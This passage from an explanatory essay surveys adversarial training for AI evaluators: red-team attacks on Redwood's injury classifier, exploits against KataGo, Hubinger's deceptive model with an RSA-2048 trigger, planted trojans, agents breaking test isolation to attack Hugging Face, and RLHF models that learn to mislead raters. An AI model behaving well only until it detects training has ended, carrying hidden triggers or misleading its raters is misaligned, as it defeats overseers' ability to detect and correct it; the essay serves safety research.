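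For the last round, which added 4,904 snippets, the contractors had a tool that used the gradient to highlight the words with the most influence on the score. Clicking a word brought up plausible replacements, sorted by how far each would lower the score. The tool therefore did part of what projected gradient descent does for images, while the contractors made sure that the edited snippets still described an injury.

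| | Ordinary training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per successful attack, with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time per successful attack, by hand | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Injurious snippets missed, out of 2,447 | 2 | 2 |
| Harmless snippets blocked | 25.5% | 24.5% |

The last two rows come from a test on 100,033 ordinary snippets, with the threshold at about 0.2%. This threshold blocks a quarter of harmless sentences, yet contractors rated the filtered stories about as good as the unfiltered ones.

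Attackers needed about twice as long after the training, but they still succeeded. The 44-minute figure is rough, with a 95% confidence interval of 31 to 67 minutes. Snippets that beat the final classifier worked nearly as well against its predecessors, so most of its remaining failures were old ones that the search had not reached. Accuracy on ordinary snippets did not change, but the classifier had missed only two of 100,033 before the training, so the test was too small to reveal even a halving of the error rate. Two misses in 100,033 is about one in 50,000, so an optimiser that drew a million snippets would come across about twenty.

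Redwood Research had aimed to build a system that never, as far as the team could tell, let an injury through. In September 2022, after some further experiments, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* judged that the work "fell well short" of this aim and that Redwood's first announcement had been too positive. A team member using the tool had since taken about 40 minutes to find a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier put the probability of injury at 0.10%, low enough for the sentence to pass.

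Much of Redwood Research's explanation concerns the search. The team told contractors to push the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping the snippet injurious, so they mostly wrote borderline cases, such as a remark hinting that somebody had killed a person the day before. Training on these cases did not remove flagrant failures. Many contractors also found one trick and repeated it, which kept working because the team updated the model only once while collecting the tool-assisted attacks. Part of the measured gain may also have come from the classifier learning to recognise the contractors' style, which would not help against an attacker who writes differently.

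The classifier had not even learned to catch the attacks it trained on very reliably. With the threshold at 50%, it passed more than 99% of the tool-assisted snippets held back for validation, most of which were injurious. It was a small model, with 304 million parameters, and Redwood Research does not regard the project as a proper negative result, since better execution might have changed the outcome. Ziegler and colleagues had also tried to fine-tune a language model to generate attacks, without success. Language models have improved enormously since 2022, so a trainer could now hope for a much stronger automated search, but whatever later optimises against the evaluator can draw on the same improvement.

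### Three defences of a Go program

Several of these explanations for failure don't apply to the board game Go. The rules allow only a limited set of moves on each turn, and the final position determines the winner, so nobody has to label anything. The best programs also play far better than any human. If adversarial training fails in Go, the cause must be either the search for attacks or what the program learns from the attacks found.

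KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, chooses its moves with a neural network and a search through possible continuations. It plays at a superhuman level with 64 "visits", the unit of search, per move. In 2022 Wang and colleagues trained an attacking program against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker won 97% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, although it loses to human amateurs. It wins by letting KataGo form a ring of connected stones and then capturing the ring, a danger that KataGo evaluates incorrectly.

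*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already adopted the first. From December 2022, a small share of KataGo's self-play training games (0.08% at first, later a few tenths of a percent) started from handwritten positions containing such rings. The defended program no longer lost to the original attacker, but retrained versions of that attacker beat it. In early 2024 the developer added positions from two of the new attacks, but another retrained attacker beat the updated program.

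The team's second defence alternated between training KataGo and training the attacker for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself until its win rate levelled off, and then the attacker trained against the new KataGo. The third defence used a different type of neural network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, and its developer had suggested that this might make large rings of stones hard to judge. The team therefore trained a Go program that used a vision transformer, which has no built-in bias towards nearby points. The program won two of its three games against professionals.

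| Defence | New attacker | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten positions, May 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| Handwritten positions, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Handwritten positions, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Handwritten positions, May 2024 | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Attacker from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
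| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Fresh attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Fresh attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The gift attack was a new kind of attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. Training this attacker took 6% as much compute as training the KataGo version it beat. Training the fresh attacker in the table took less than 5% as much compute as training its opponent, and this attacker had never played against any of the intermediate versions from the nine rounds.

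All the other attacks in the table used rings, which differed in size, position and the stones inside them. People find every variant about equally easy to defend against, but KataGo had to learn each one separately. In the nine-round experiment, it usually won more than 95% of games against the attacker it had just trained against when it searched a little before each move, and it stayed strong against earlier attackers too. Despite many examples of the failure, it did not learn the general rule, which an amateur can pick up from a short explanation.

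Some of these results favour the defence. The fresh attacker's win rate fell to 4% once the defender searched more, so nine rounds had made the program harder to beat with that method. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack takes little compute, and they think that a large enough collection of attacks might produce a robust program. The obstacle was finding those attacks, since the attacking side used 18 times as much compute as the defending side over the nine rounds. They also suggest letting the program go on learning while opponents try to exploit it. That would suit a game better than it would suit plans, where one loss may be irreversible.

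*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, an earlier essay from the same organisation, concluded that adversarial robustness had received much attention but seen only modest progress. The Go experiments are consistent with that, and they probably understate how hard it would be to make an evaluator of plans robust. The Go attackers were weak players trained with a fraction of the defender's compute, whereas a superintelligent optimiser would more likely have the advantage in both skill and compute.

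### Failures that nobody can produce on demand

In Go, the trainers could at least have found each new attack by searching longer. For some failures, no search that they can afford would help. The standard example, due to Paul Christiano, concerns RSA-2048, a published number of 2,048 binary digits that is the product of two primes. When Hubinger discussed the example in 2019, nobody had found the primes. Imagine a system that works as follows:

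1. It checks whether its input contains two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is RSA-2048.
2. If it does, the system misbehaves.
3. Otherwise, the system behaves perfectly.

A computer can multiply two numbers and check the result in a tiny fraction of a second, but to find an input that passes the check, the inner search would have to factorise RSA-2048. Adversarial training would therefore find no failures, even if the adversary fully understood the program. Once somebody published the factors, anyone could use them to trigger the failure.

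The equivalent for plans is an evaluator that gives its highest score to any plan with the two primes in a footnote. The difference between the two searches is extreme in this case because a superintelligent optimiser might be able to compute the primes, while the trainers cannot.

In general, the system waits for a condition that is easier to check than to bring about. In the factorisation case, an adversary can at least prove that a triggering input exists. Other conditions are worse, because no one knows whether any input meets them. For instance, a hash function turns any text into a string of digits of fixed length, and a system could wait for a text that a standard hash function turns into all zeros. Such a text very probably exists, but no one can produce it or prove that it exists.

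Training might produce such a system if the model is deceptive, which is Hubinger's concern. A deceptive model behaves well in training in order to get through it and intends to behave differently afterwards. It therefore has a reason to look for signs that training is over, and information that could not have been available during training is an excellent sign. An ordinary evaluator has no such intention, and it would be surprising if training gave it a test for prime factors by accident. But it may still fail on situations that trainers cannot reproduce. For example, a health service's evaluator may have to judge plans that depend on a drug nobody has invented, and nobody can now write out such a plan in the detail that a real proposal would contain.

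### Relaxed adversarial training

Christiano's response is to ask less of the adversary. It no longer has to produce an input on which the model fails and may instead describe a class of such inputs, for example "any input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". Such a description is a *pseudo-input*. Hubinger developed the proposal into a training procedure, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The adversary examines the model and proposes a pseudo-input $\alpha$.
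2. An overseer estimates how likely it is that a real input will fit the description.
3. The overseer also estimates how likely the model is to behave unacceptably on an input that does fit.
4. Training penalises the model according to the product of the two estimates, and the adversary searches again.

The overseer is a stronger version of the model itself, with people involved at least at the beginning. "Unacceptable" is narrower than "wrong", because a model can make honest mistakes or do nothing useful and still be acceptable. Christiano wants a standard that makes a hard task only slightly harder, but is strict enough that people can be content with any model that always meets it and does well on average.

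If $C$ is the event that the model behaves unacceptably on an input in real use, the penalty relies on the approximation

$$P(C)\;\approx\;\max_{\alpha}\;P(\alpha)\,P(C\mid\alpha)$$

where all the probabilities refer to inputs in real use. Suppose that the overseer expects the factors of RSA-2048 to turn up on one occasion in a thousand and is certain that the model would misbehave when they did. The penalty is then based on a probability of 0.001, and nobody has had to factorise anything.

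The weighting by $P(\alpha)$ also deals with a problem in Christiano's version. An adversary with complete freedom could offer a description such as "inputs that would make this model want to kill everyone", and no model could be safe on every such description. Christiano would forbid such descriptions, while Hubinger allows them but gives them little weight if the inputs they describe almost never occur.

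However, $P(\alpha)P(C\mid\alpha)$ is the probability that the description fits and the model misbehaves. This cannot exceed $P(C)$, so the approximation is a lower bound. If a model has ten separate triggers, each with a probability of 0.001, and no available description covers more than one of them, the formula gives 0.001 while the true risk may be close to 0.01. The adversary needs descriptions broad enough to cover most of the ways the model can misbehave.

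The overseer must recognise unacceptable behaviour and have a reasonable idea of which situations will arise in use. Its hardest task is to predict what the model would do on an input that the overseer cannot construct, and so cannot test by running the model. The only way to know how the system above reacts to the factors is to find the multiplication test inside it and trace what follows. Hubinger therefore makes success depend on transparency tools, which are methods for working out from a network's internals what it computes. These tools must work even if the model is trying to mislead them. Two networks can also compute the same function in very different ways, so a model could contain the test in a form that nobody would recognise.

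A perceptive overseer does not help if the adversary cannot find the right description, or if training cannot reach any model that can convince the overseer it is safe. Because the overseer derives from the model being examined, a model that has already gone wrong might also produce an overseer that conceals the problem. Hubinger suggests building the overseer from an earlier version of the model that people still trust. If that overseer detects a problem, trainers can search the saved versions for the point where the problem began and retrain from just before it.

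Relaxed adversarial training replaces a set of inputs with a set of descriptions of inputs. This helps in the factorisation example, because one short phrase covers inputs that no trainer can produce. But somebody still has to choose the language of the descriptions, and the search will miss any failure that the language cannot express. Labelling also becomes harder, because the overseer has to judge a whole class of unseen cases instead of one case in front of them.

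Honest mistakes are a further problem for an evaluator. Many of them do little harm in a system that acts, but an optimiser seeks out the plans that an evaluator overrates. One could redefine "unacceptable" to include any serious overrating. But never overrating a bad plan is most of what makes evaluation hard, so the new standard would fail Christiano's requirement that it add little difficulty. The proposal therefore suits deliberate misbehaviour better than ordinary error. Hubinger's 2019 version was also theoretical, with no experiments.

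### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training makes the search easier in a way that researchers can already carry out. A neural network processes its input in layers, and the numbers that each layer passes to the next are its activations. The adversary leaves the input alone and alters the activations partway through. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, write the objective as

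$$\min_{\theta}\;\sum_i\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|_p\le\varepsilon}\;L\big(g_{\theta_2}(f_{\theta_1}(x_i)+\delta_i),\;y_i\big)$$

Here $f_{\theta_1}$ is the part of the network up to the chosen layer, $g_{\theta_2}$ is the rest, and $\theta$ stands for the parameters of both. For each training example $x_i$, the network computes the activations $f_{\theta_1}(x_i)$. Projected gradient descent then searches for the change $\delta_i$, no larger than $\varepsilon$, that most increases the loss. The rest of the network computes an output from the altered activations, and training updates all the parameters to bring that output back to the original label $y_i$. This differs from the min-max formula for images only in where the adversary acts.

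A network's later activations may represent the concepts it uses in a more compact form than the input does. Suppose that the system with the factorisation test has an activation that is switched on exactly when the factors are present. The search could switch it on directly, without the factors, and developers could then observe the misbehaviour and train it away. Most combinations of activations correspond to no real input, so this search can reach failures that a search over inputs cannot. Casper and colleagues alter activations only in training, to protect against problems that nobody has identified. They do not expect any real attacker to alter them.

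For that purpose, the choice of layer is critical. An adversary that acts on a layer before the multiplication test may still have to supply something that resembles the two primes, whereas one small change may be enough if it acts after the test.

The experiments involved trojans, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. The team planted several in each model by tampering with its training data, then trained the model further on clean data using latent attacks, ordinary adversarial training or random changes to the activations. None of the methods had access to the triggers. The ordinary adversarial training altered pixels for images and, for text, the lists of numbers that represent words in a language model. The team ran each method at many settings, plotted robustness against accuracy on clean data, and scored the method by the area under the curve of best trade-offs.

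On ImageNet photographs, latent training improved this area by 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did when the test used 18 kinds of attack absent from training. The advantage was also 68% for trojans triggered by a small patch, but only 1.5% for trojans triggered by a natural feature. Most of the training runs with pixel attacks made the network more vulnerable to the unfamiliar attacks.

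The second experiment used Redwood Research's injury data and a classifier of the same type, with the adversary acting on the third of its 24 hidden layers. Latent training was again better than ordinary adversarial training, but by only 1.1% on the attacks that Redwood's contractors wrote and 1.0% on trojans. The advantage was clearest at settings that balanced robustness and ordinary accuracy.

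The third experiment tested, using two datasets, whether training could make Llama-2-7b-chat, a seven-billion-parameter language model, forget undesirable text and eight planted trojans. For undesirable text, latent training matched ordinary adversarial training on one dataset and beat it on the other. For trojans, latent training did better on the first dataset and worse on the second, although the trojans were the same. At some settings, each of the three methods strengthened a trojan, and a trainer who did not know the trigger would have had no way to notice.

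The evidence is good for images, slight for text classification and mixed for text generation. The planted triggers were simple, such as a keyword, and a trigger that tests for prime factors might be much harder for the method to activate. Casper and colleagues found the method less predictable than ordinary adversarial training and sensitive to the choice of layer. They did not test it against jailbreaks. Tseng and colleagues still suggest it, along with relaxed adversarial training, as a possible way to make the search for Go attacks more efficient.

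This method also uses an attack set, which is again a ball of radius $\varepsilon$, but around a list of activations. Casper and colleagues found no principled way to choose or interpret the radius. A hidden test that the network spreads over many activations may lie outside any ball a trainer would think to use.

The method also keeps the assumption that altering an example doesn't change its correct label, so every altered example retains the label $y_i$. A person can check this for pixels by confirming that the altered picture still shows a seven, but nobody can look at altered activations and say which plan they represent, or whether they represent any. Suppose some activations in the health service's evaluator record whether patients get treated. A change large enough to reverse them may turn a good plan into a bad one, and if training still uses the old score, the evaluator learns to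 ignore treatment. A smaller $\varepsilon$ makes this less likely, but it also means the search can find fewer failures.

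## Labelling what the search finds

Adversarial training on images needs no new labels, because the trainers copy each picture's label to its altered versions. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a record-setting classifier of CIFAR10 photographs on 500 million examples, most of them computer-generated. They altered each example with a ten-step search, and nobody had to look at the altered pictures to label them.

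### The assumption behind a copied label

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, state the assumption with the help of an imaginary oracle $O$. The oracle gives the correct class of any picture, or the mark $\bot$ if the picture shows nothing that people could label. Copying is sound if

$$O(x+\delta)=O(x)\quad\text{for every training picture } x \text{ and every } \delta\in\mathcal{S}$$

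How large the attack set may be depends on the smallest change that gives a picture a different correct class:

$$\varepsilon^*(x)=\min\{\|\delta\| : O(x+\delta)\notin\{O(x),\bot\}\}$$

The label copied from $x$ is correct for every picture in the ball around $x$ as long as the ball's radius $\varepsilon$ is less than $\varepsilon^*(x)$. At $\varepsilon^*(x)$ or above, the ball contains at least one picture from another class, and the copied label is wrong for that picture.

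The inner search makes this worse, because it looks for the altered picture with the greatest loss against the copied label. Suppose a few extra strokes turn a 3 into a 5, and the classifier recognises the 5. Its loss against the label "3" is large, so the search returns this picture as a failure and training pushes the classifier towards calling it a 3. A network trained this way can learn to ignore changes that alter the correct label. Tramèr and colleagues call a picture an "invariance-based adversarial example" when its correct class has changed but the model's answer has not.

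### Digits and photographs whose labels changed

To measure how often this happens on MNIST, the team drew 100 test digits for each type of attack. An automated procedure looked for the most similar digit of another class, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and altered the original towards it within a set limit. One team member also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor. Forty people then each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unmodified. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a label other than the original.

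| Permitted change | Automated attack | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| A small number of pixels, changed by any amount (median 25 of 784 in successful attacks) | 55% | |
| Every pixel, by up to 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| Every pixel, by up to 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The limit of 0.3 is the one Mądry and colleagues used for training, and it is well below the 0.5 at which any digit can become a grey square. Even so, about a fifth of the altered digits in this experiment no longer matched their original labels, and a better search might have found more.

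One of the networks that Tramèr and colleagues tested was mathematically proven to be at least 87% accurate on the test digits against any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 automated examples at that limit, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the human label only 63% of the time. On the handmade examples, agreement with the human label fell to 12%, about the rate expected from guessing among ten digits. The proof is valid, but it defines a correct answer as one that matches the label copied from the original digit. Ordinary robustness tests use the same definition, so they cannot detect the problem.

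Adversarial training appeared to cause some of the damage. On the digits whose class had changed within the 0.3 limit, an undefended network agreed with people 33% of the time, and the network that Mądry and colleagues had trained never did. That comparison covers only about twenty digits, but a further test on a series of networks showed the same pattern: the larger the perturbations a network was trained against, the less often it agreed with people.

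Photographs have the same problem at a much smaller perturbation. Bartoldson and colleagues allowed each colour value to change by 8/255, about 3% of its range. Their network classified 73.71% of the 10,000 test pictures correctly under attack. Three members of the team and GPT-4, an AI model, then tried to classify the 2,629 attacked pictures that had fooled the network. The team accepted the original label if two of the four raters chose it, or if one person chose it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 labels no longer fitted the attacked pictures, so more than a quarter of the network's apparent errors may have been errors in the labels.

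In 39% of those 727 cases, the network and most of the people gave the same "wrong" answer. The attack had, for example, added features of a bird or a deer to the picture. The copied label seems wrong in such a case, since the correct label for a picture is more or less what attentive people see in it.

If people would have classified the other 7,371 attacked pictures correctly, average human accuracy on the whole set would be 90.46%. This figure is rough because the raters were few and belonged to the team. It agrees with a separate projection from the team's training runs, in which accuracy levels off near 90% however much computing power goes into training. The problem may also affect training data, but the evidence is a single example, in which a ten-step training attack on a picture of a horse produced something between a horse and a dog.

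When the search starts without an original picture, there is no label to copy. In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018) trained a generator to draw pictures of a requested class, then searched for drawings that a classifier got wrong. They labelled each drawing by majority vote among five crowd workers. For drawings that fooled two MNIST classifiers with proofs of robustness, the majority saw the requested digit 86.6% and 88.8% of the time. For drawings that fooled adversarially trained classifiers of digits and faces, the rates ranged from 84.2% to 91.1%. The same procedure gave the right answer for 99.6% of ordinary MNIST digits. The rates for drawings of a 1 were much lower than for the rest, at 48.3% and 57.3%, so a trainer who trusted the requested label would have mislabelled about half of them.

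These label errors are common among the search results because the search looks for disagreement between the model and the label, and either can be wrong. Suppose the model is wrong on 1% of inputs and the label on 0.1%, never both. Label errors then make up about 9% of the disagreements. If training reduces the model's error rate to 0.1%, they make up half, and at 0.01% they make up 91%. As the model improves, label errors make up a larger share of the remaining "failures", and training on these errors makes the model worse.

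Researchers have partial solutions to the labelling problem for images. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (Addepalli, Jain and Sriramanan, 2022) studies changes of up to 16/255, which alter the correct class of some photographs but not others. Its training method tries to match the network's answers to human ones, and it outperformed earlier defences at both that limit and the usual 8/255.

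Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) describe a subtler error in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*. An altered picture of a cat may still look most like a cat but be more ambiguous than the original. If the correct description is now "90% cat, 10% something else", copying the label "cat" to many such pictures is equivalent to mislabelling one in ten. They prove a lower bound on the share of wrong labels, whose leading term is proportional to $\varepsilon(1-q)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the size of the perturbation and $q$ is the average probability of the labelled class before the attack. Larger perturbations and less clear originals therefore produce more wrong labels. Their remedy replaces the copied label with adjusted probabilities from an adversarially trained network, and it improved results across several models and datasets. An evaluator of plans could hardly use this remedy, because the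 labels would come from the function whose reliability is in doubt.

### Passing a label from one plan to another

Suppose there are three plans to vaccinate a remote district. Plan A is 200 words long and supplies village clinics with vaccine in refrigerators set to 5 °C. Plan B has the same wording, except that the temperature is −5 °C. Freezing ruins this vaccine, so under plan B the nurses give everyone a useless injection and record them as protected. Plan C sends nurses from house to house with cool boxes and reaches as many people as plan A, but the two plans have hardly any sentences in common.

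If we measure the distance between two plans by the share of words that differ, B is 0.5% away from A and C is perhaps 90% away. Suppose every plan in a ball around A gets A's label. A ball large enough to include C also includes B, and one small enough to exclude B contains only A.

Suppose experts gave A a score of 0.9 and the trainers copy this score to B. An evaluator that correctly gives B a score of 0.1 has a squared error of $0.8^2=0.64$, while one that overlooks the minus sign has an error of zero. The inner search would report the correct score as a serious failure, and the evaluator would be trained to ignore the temperature.

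A better measure of distance would help, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that a fully adequate one is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. They call a distance aligned with the oracle if every input is closer to all inputs of its own class than to any input of another class. With such a distance and one labelled example from each class, one could classify every input correctly by giving it the label of the nearest example. So a designer cannot expect to find an aligned distance between plans first and then use it to train the evaluator, because finding that distance would already provide a perfect way to tell good plans from bad ones.

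The proof doesn't rule out copying labels across particular changes that people know to be harmless. Correcting a plan's spelling, translating it accurately or adding an empty remark about a pilot study doesn't change its value. Trainers could generate thousands of such variants from each plan that experts have judged, and an evaluator trained on them should be harder to exploit through wording. On MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues added small rotations and shifts to adversarial training. The resulting networks agreed with people more often than adversarially trained networks without these changes, but those trained against large perturbations still did worse than an undefended network. Copying labels between variants of a plan extends a judgement to new versions of it, but gives no label for a plan that works in a new way, which a capable optimiser is likely to produce.

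### Whether the boundary is smooth enough to learn

Commenters on Davis's post disagreed about whether the boundary between good and bad plans is fairly regular once a model represents plans in a sensible way. If it is, the difficulty may lie only in comparing texts. One commenter doubted that there is a smooth boundary between profitable and unprofitable business plans. For some plans, a tiny change in wording slightly changes what people do, which then drastically changes the outcome.

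The commenter made a comparison with Newton's method, which solves an equation by starting from a guess and improving it repeatedly. The equation $x^3-2x^2-11x+12=0$ has the solutions −3, 1 and 4. Newton's method reaches 4 if it starts from 2.35287527 but −3 if it starts from 2.35284172. Near such points, the boundary between starting values that lead to different solutions is a fractal, with finer detail at every magnification. The commenter accepted that most plans are nowhere near such a boundary, but an adversary can select plans that are close to one.

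Another reader replied that a boundary need not be smooth for a machine to learn it. The reader argued that some function maps business plans to profits, and that if a learned approximation of it fails on artificial plans, the tools are defective but the problem is not hopeless. A further suggestion was that fewer than twenty features, such as costs, sales, growth and governance, might each have a threshold that a sound plan must pass. The first commenter thought such a model would do better than chance, which is good enough for a venture capitalist but not for someone who needs robustness. Nobody in the exchange had measurements on real plans.

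Newton's method partly supports the reply. A program of a few lines can label every starting value correctly by running the method, however intricate the boundary is. But someone who had only a list of labelled starting values could not safely extend a label to a value 0.00003 away. So a reliable evaluator is possible in principle even when the boundary is irregular, but labels copied from nearby cases are unreliable close to the boundary. Designers could ask for plans that are far from the boundary, which would still succeed if people carried them out slightly wrongly. To confirm that a plan is this robust, somebody would have to judge many variants of it.

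### The cost of asking people

The alternative is to ask people about each plan that the search finds. For pictures this is cheap. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) collected more than 34,000 ratings of whether pictures looked altered from 346 participants. They recommend 18-minute sessions and suggest pay of about £9 an hour, or roughly three pence per rating. Statistical confidence still requires many ratings. In *How Real Is Real?*, which describes an earlier version of the project, Fazlija, Orlov and colleagues (2024) planned to use at least 600 participants to test one attack on one model, with ten ratings for each of 6,000 pictures.

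A serious plan takes longer to judge. Suppose 100 experts work full time, each plan takes one expert five working days, and nobody checks anyone else's work. The group then produces an average of 20 labels per working day. The table shows how long the group would need to match the numbers of examples in earlier experiments, assuming 220 working days a year.

| Examples | Where the number comes from | Time for 100 experts |
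|---|---|---|
| 1,492 | Handwritten attacks on the injury classifier | 75 working days |
| 18,910 | All attacks in the three rounds on the injury classifier | 4.3 years |
| 80,000 | Generated digits added in each round by Dunn and colleagues | 18 years |
| 500 million | Training examples used by Bartoldson and colleagues | 114,000 years |

The photographs in the last row did not need 500 million human judgements, so the comparison is unfair, but it shows how much work copying the labels saved. A well-funded organisation could manage the first row, but the injury classifier still had flagrant failures after more than twelve times as many attacks. A large modern model may learn more from each example than that classifier did. But KataGo was trained on a great many games in which it lost a ring of stones, and it still did not learn the general rule.

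The time per label matters as much as the number of labels. If the group could label each plan in an hour instead of five eight-hour days, it could label all 18,910 examples in 24 working days. Some faults can be found in an hour, such as the letters to old addresses in the waiting-list plan. But five days may be too short to judge a plan to redesign a country's electricity grid, and having a second expert check each judgement would halve the group's output.

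The search itself also needs labels, which raises the cost further. For images, the search measures the loss against the copied label at every step. For plans, the search has the evaluator's score for a candidate but not the candidate's true value, so it cannot distinguish a failure from a good plan that was scored correctly. The trainers have to pay for labels to tell them apart. If 46% of the suspicious plans were bad, the same share as among the handwritten attacks on the injury classifier, 1,000 labels would yield 460 confirmed failures. If only 5% were bad, they would yield 50. The good plans are still useful as training examples, but they do not correct an overrated score.

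The experts' schedule also limits the number of rounds. If the trainers want ten rounds of search and retraining within the 50 days, each round gets 100 labels and lasts at least a week.

### Labels that only execution would reveal

Some labels cannot be obtained when the trainers need them. A person can recognise a cat straight away, and a program can play a game of Go to the end and count the points, but a change to the pension system may take thirty years to show its main effects. By then the optimiser will have finished its work, and the evaluator will have scored many other plans without that label.

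Testing plans on a small scale gives labels sooner, but few of them. If a health service has 40 regions and each can test one plan a year, 1,000 labels take 25 years. Each trial also shows only what happened under the plan tested, so somebody has to estimate what would have happened otherwise to judge whether the plan was better. A plan that works in one region may also fail nationally, for instance because it depends on hiring nurses away from neighbouring regions.

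Even a complete record of the outcome may give the wrong label. A reckless plan with a 1% chance of disaster succeeds 99 times out of 100, so anyone who judges it by its result will usually call it good. People would have to carry out the plan about 300 times to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one disaster, since $0.99^{299}\approx 0.05$. An evaluator needs to know the plan's expected value given what people could know in advance, and no single outcome reveals that.

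Harm may also stay hidden after the plan has run. In the vaccination example, plan B leaves clinic records that look exactly like plan A's. The difference appears only if someone tests people's blood or the disease arrives. If a plan alters the measurements, for example by editing the hospital database, people may never learn what it did.

Adversarial training most needs labels for the worst plans that the evaluator rates highly, but nobody should carry out those plans to see what happens. If people execute only the plans they approve of, the outcomes can correct some overconfidence, but they will include few of the disasters people foresaw and provide little evidence about how the rejected plans would have ended.

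Trainers can safely run some plans in isolation. A proposed software change can run on a test machine thousands of times, so its labels are nearly as easy to obtain as those in Go, provided that the tests cover what matters and the isolation holds. The isolation failed in a test of this sort when the agents being tested attacked Hugging Face. For plans that involve people, institutions or the climate, trainers can use a simulation's predictions as labels. The evaluator then learns the simulation's errors too, so a search for high scores will favour plans that the simulation overrates. If a plan could do irreversible damage and no simulation is good enough, the only label available is a forecast by people who have studied the plan.

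## When the labeller can be misled or has no settled answer

A forecast by experts who have studied a plan can fail as a label in two ways. The experts may get the answer wrong, for instance by missing the minus sign in the vaccination plan. A correct answer exists in that case, and more time or better information might lead them to it. They may also agree about everything the plan would cause but not know whether the result is good, because their values don't settle the question, and then more facts about the plan would not help.

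As before, $V(p)$ is the true value of plan $p$ and $h(p)$ is the judgement people give it. $h(p)$ differs from $V(p)$ when the experts are wrong, and there is no $V(p)$ to match when their values don't settle the question. Adversarial training can't repair either failure, because it only brings the evaluator's score closer to $h(p)$. If it succeeded completely, the evaluator would agree with people about every plan, and an optimiser searching for the highest score would find whatever people rate most highly, even if they rate it highly by mistake.

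### Small changes that alter what people see

Vision researchers have generally assumed that people are immune to the small changes that fool image classifiers. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) tested that assumption with photographs of animals. Each photograph consisted of 150,528 colour values between 0 and 1, and the researchers measured the size of a change by straight-line distance. Two natural photographs are typically about 130 apart. According to the project page, studies of attacks usually stay at or below size 3. Random changes of up to size 30 do not affect which animal people report. A change of size 30, spread evenly over the picture, moves each colour value by about 8% of its range.

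The team used four versions of the same network, one with ordinary training and three with adversarial training against changes of up to size 1, 3 and 10. They then used projected gradient descent to search for changes to a picture that would drive a network away from the right animal, or towards a particular wrong one. The 119 participants, recruited online, saw each altered picture for a fifth of a second and then chose one of nine animals, with no time limit.

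Changes designed against the ordinary network had almost no effect on people, but those designed against the network trained at size 3 had a very large effect. With changes of size 30, about 90% of people's answers no longer named the original animal. When the search aimed at a particular animal, people chose that animal about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Blending in a real photograph of the target animal, up to the same size of change, had no effect. The starting picture made little difference. People chose the target animal 55% of the time when the search started from assorted internet pictures and 70% when it started from random noise, although for some animals the pictures made from noise were often unconvincing.

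Adversarial training at a larger size did not always make a network a better guide to human perception. The network trained at size 3 was much more effective than the one trained at size 1. The one trained at size 10 was about as good as the size 3 network at steering people towards a chosen animal, but less efficient at simply disrupting their answers. Disrupting people's answers also took a change about twice as large as disrupting those of a second network trained in the same way at size 3.

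In *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, Davis reads this as good news, because if an attack on the robust network also fools people, the network must be recognising much the same animals as they do. He relates the result to a 2018 disagreement between Yudkowsky and Christiano. Yudkowsky expected learned functions to keep strange errors that a powerful intelligence could find, and did not think any realistic amount of computing power would remove them. Christiano guessed that classifying every perturbed picture correctly takes a larger network and more data than classifying most of them, and that adversarial training would probably work with enough of both. Davis thinks the experiment is some evidence for Christiano's view, though he says he is not an expert.

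The commenter who raised the problem of labels cites the same experiment as a sign that people are not fully robust either. This is compatible with Davis's reading, because Davis is concerned with how closely a network can agree with people, while the commenter is asking whether people are a safe standard.

Someone who sees a cat in an altered photograph of a dog may or may not be mistaken, depending on what the label is meant to describe. If it describes what the picture looks like, the alteration has changed the correct label, as it did for the altered digits that Tramèr and colleagues studied. If it describes the animal that was photographed, the person is wrong. Judging a plan is like the second case, because a plan can look good to its readers without being good.

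This makes the experiment rather worrying for anyone training an evaluator of plans. The ordinary network was useless for finding changes that affect people, and the robust network was good at it because it agreed with people more closely. Adversarial training might likewise make an evaluator a better tool for finding whatever misleads its own labellers. This extrapolates a long way from glimpses of animal photographs. The effect held for viewing times between 0.1 and 0.8 seconds, but an expert may study a plan for a week. The team also doesn't claim that every picture has a neighbour of this kind, and it worked mainly with one type of network.

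### Raters whom a trained model misled

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provides more direct evidence for questions with known answers. It studies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training a chatbot against a reward model. The paper distinguishes true correctness, human ratings and the reward used in training, which correspond to $V$, $h$ and $E_\theta$. The reward model learns from people and inherits some of their weaknesses, so the team expected that a language model that exploits the reward model would also mislead people, even if nobody intended it to.

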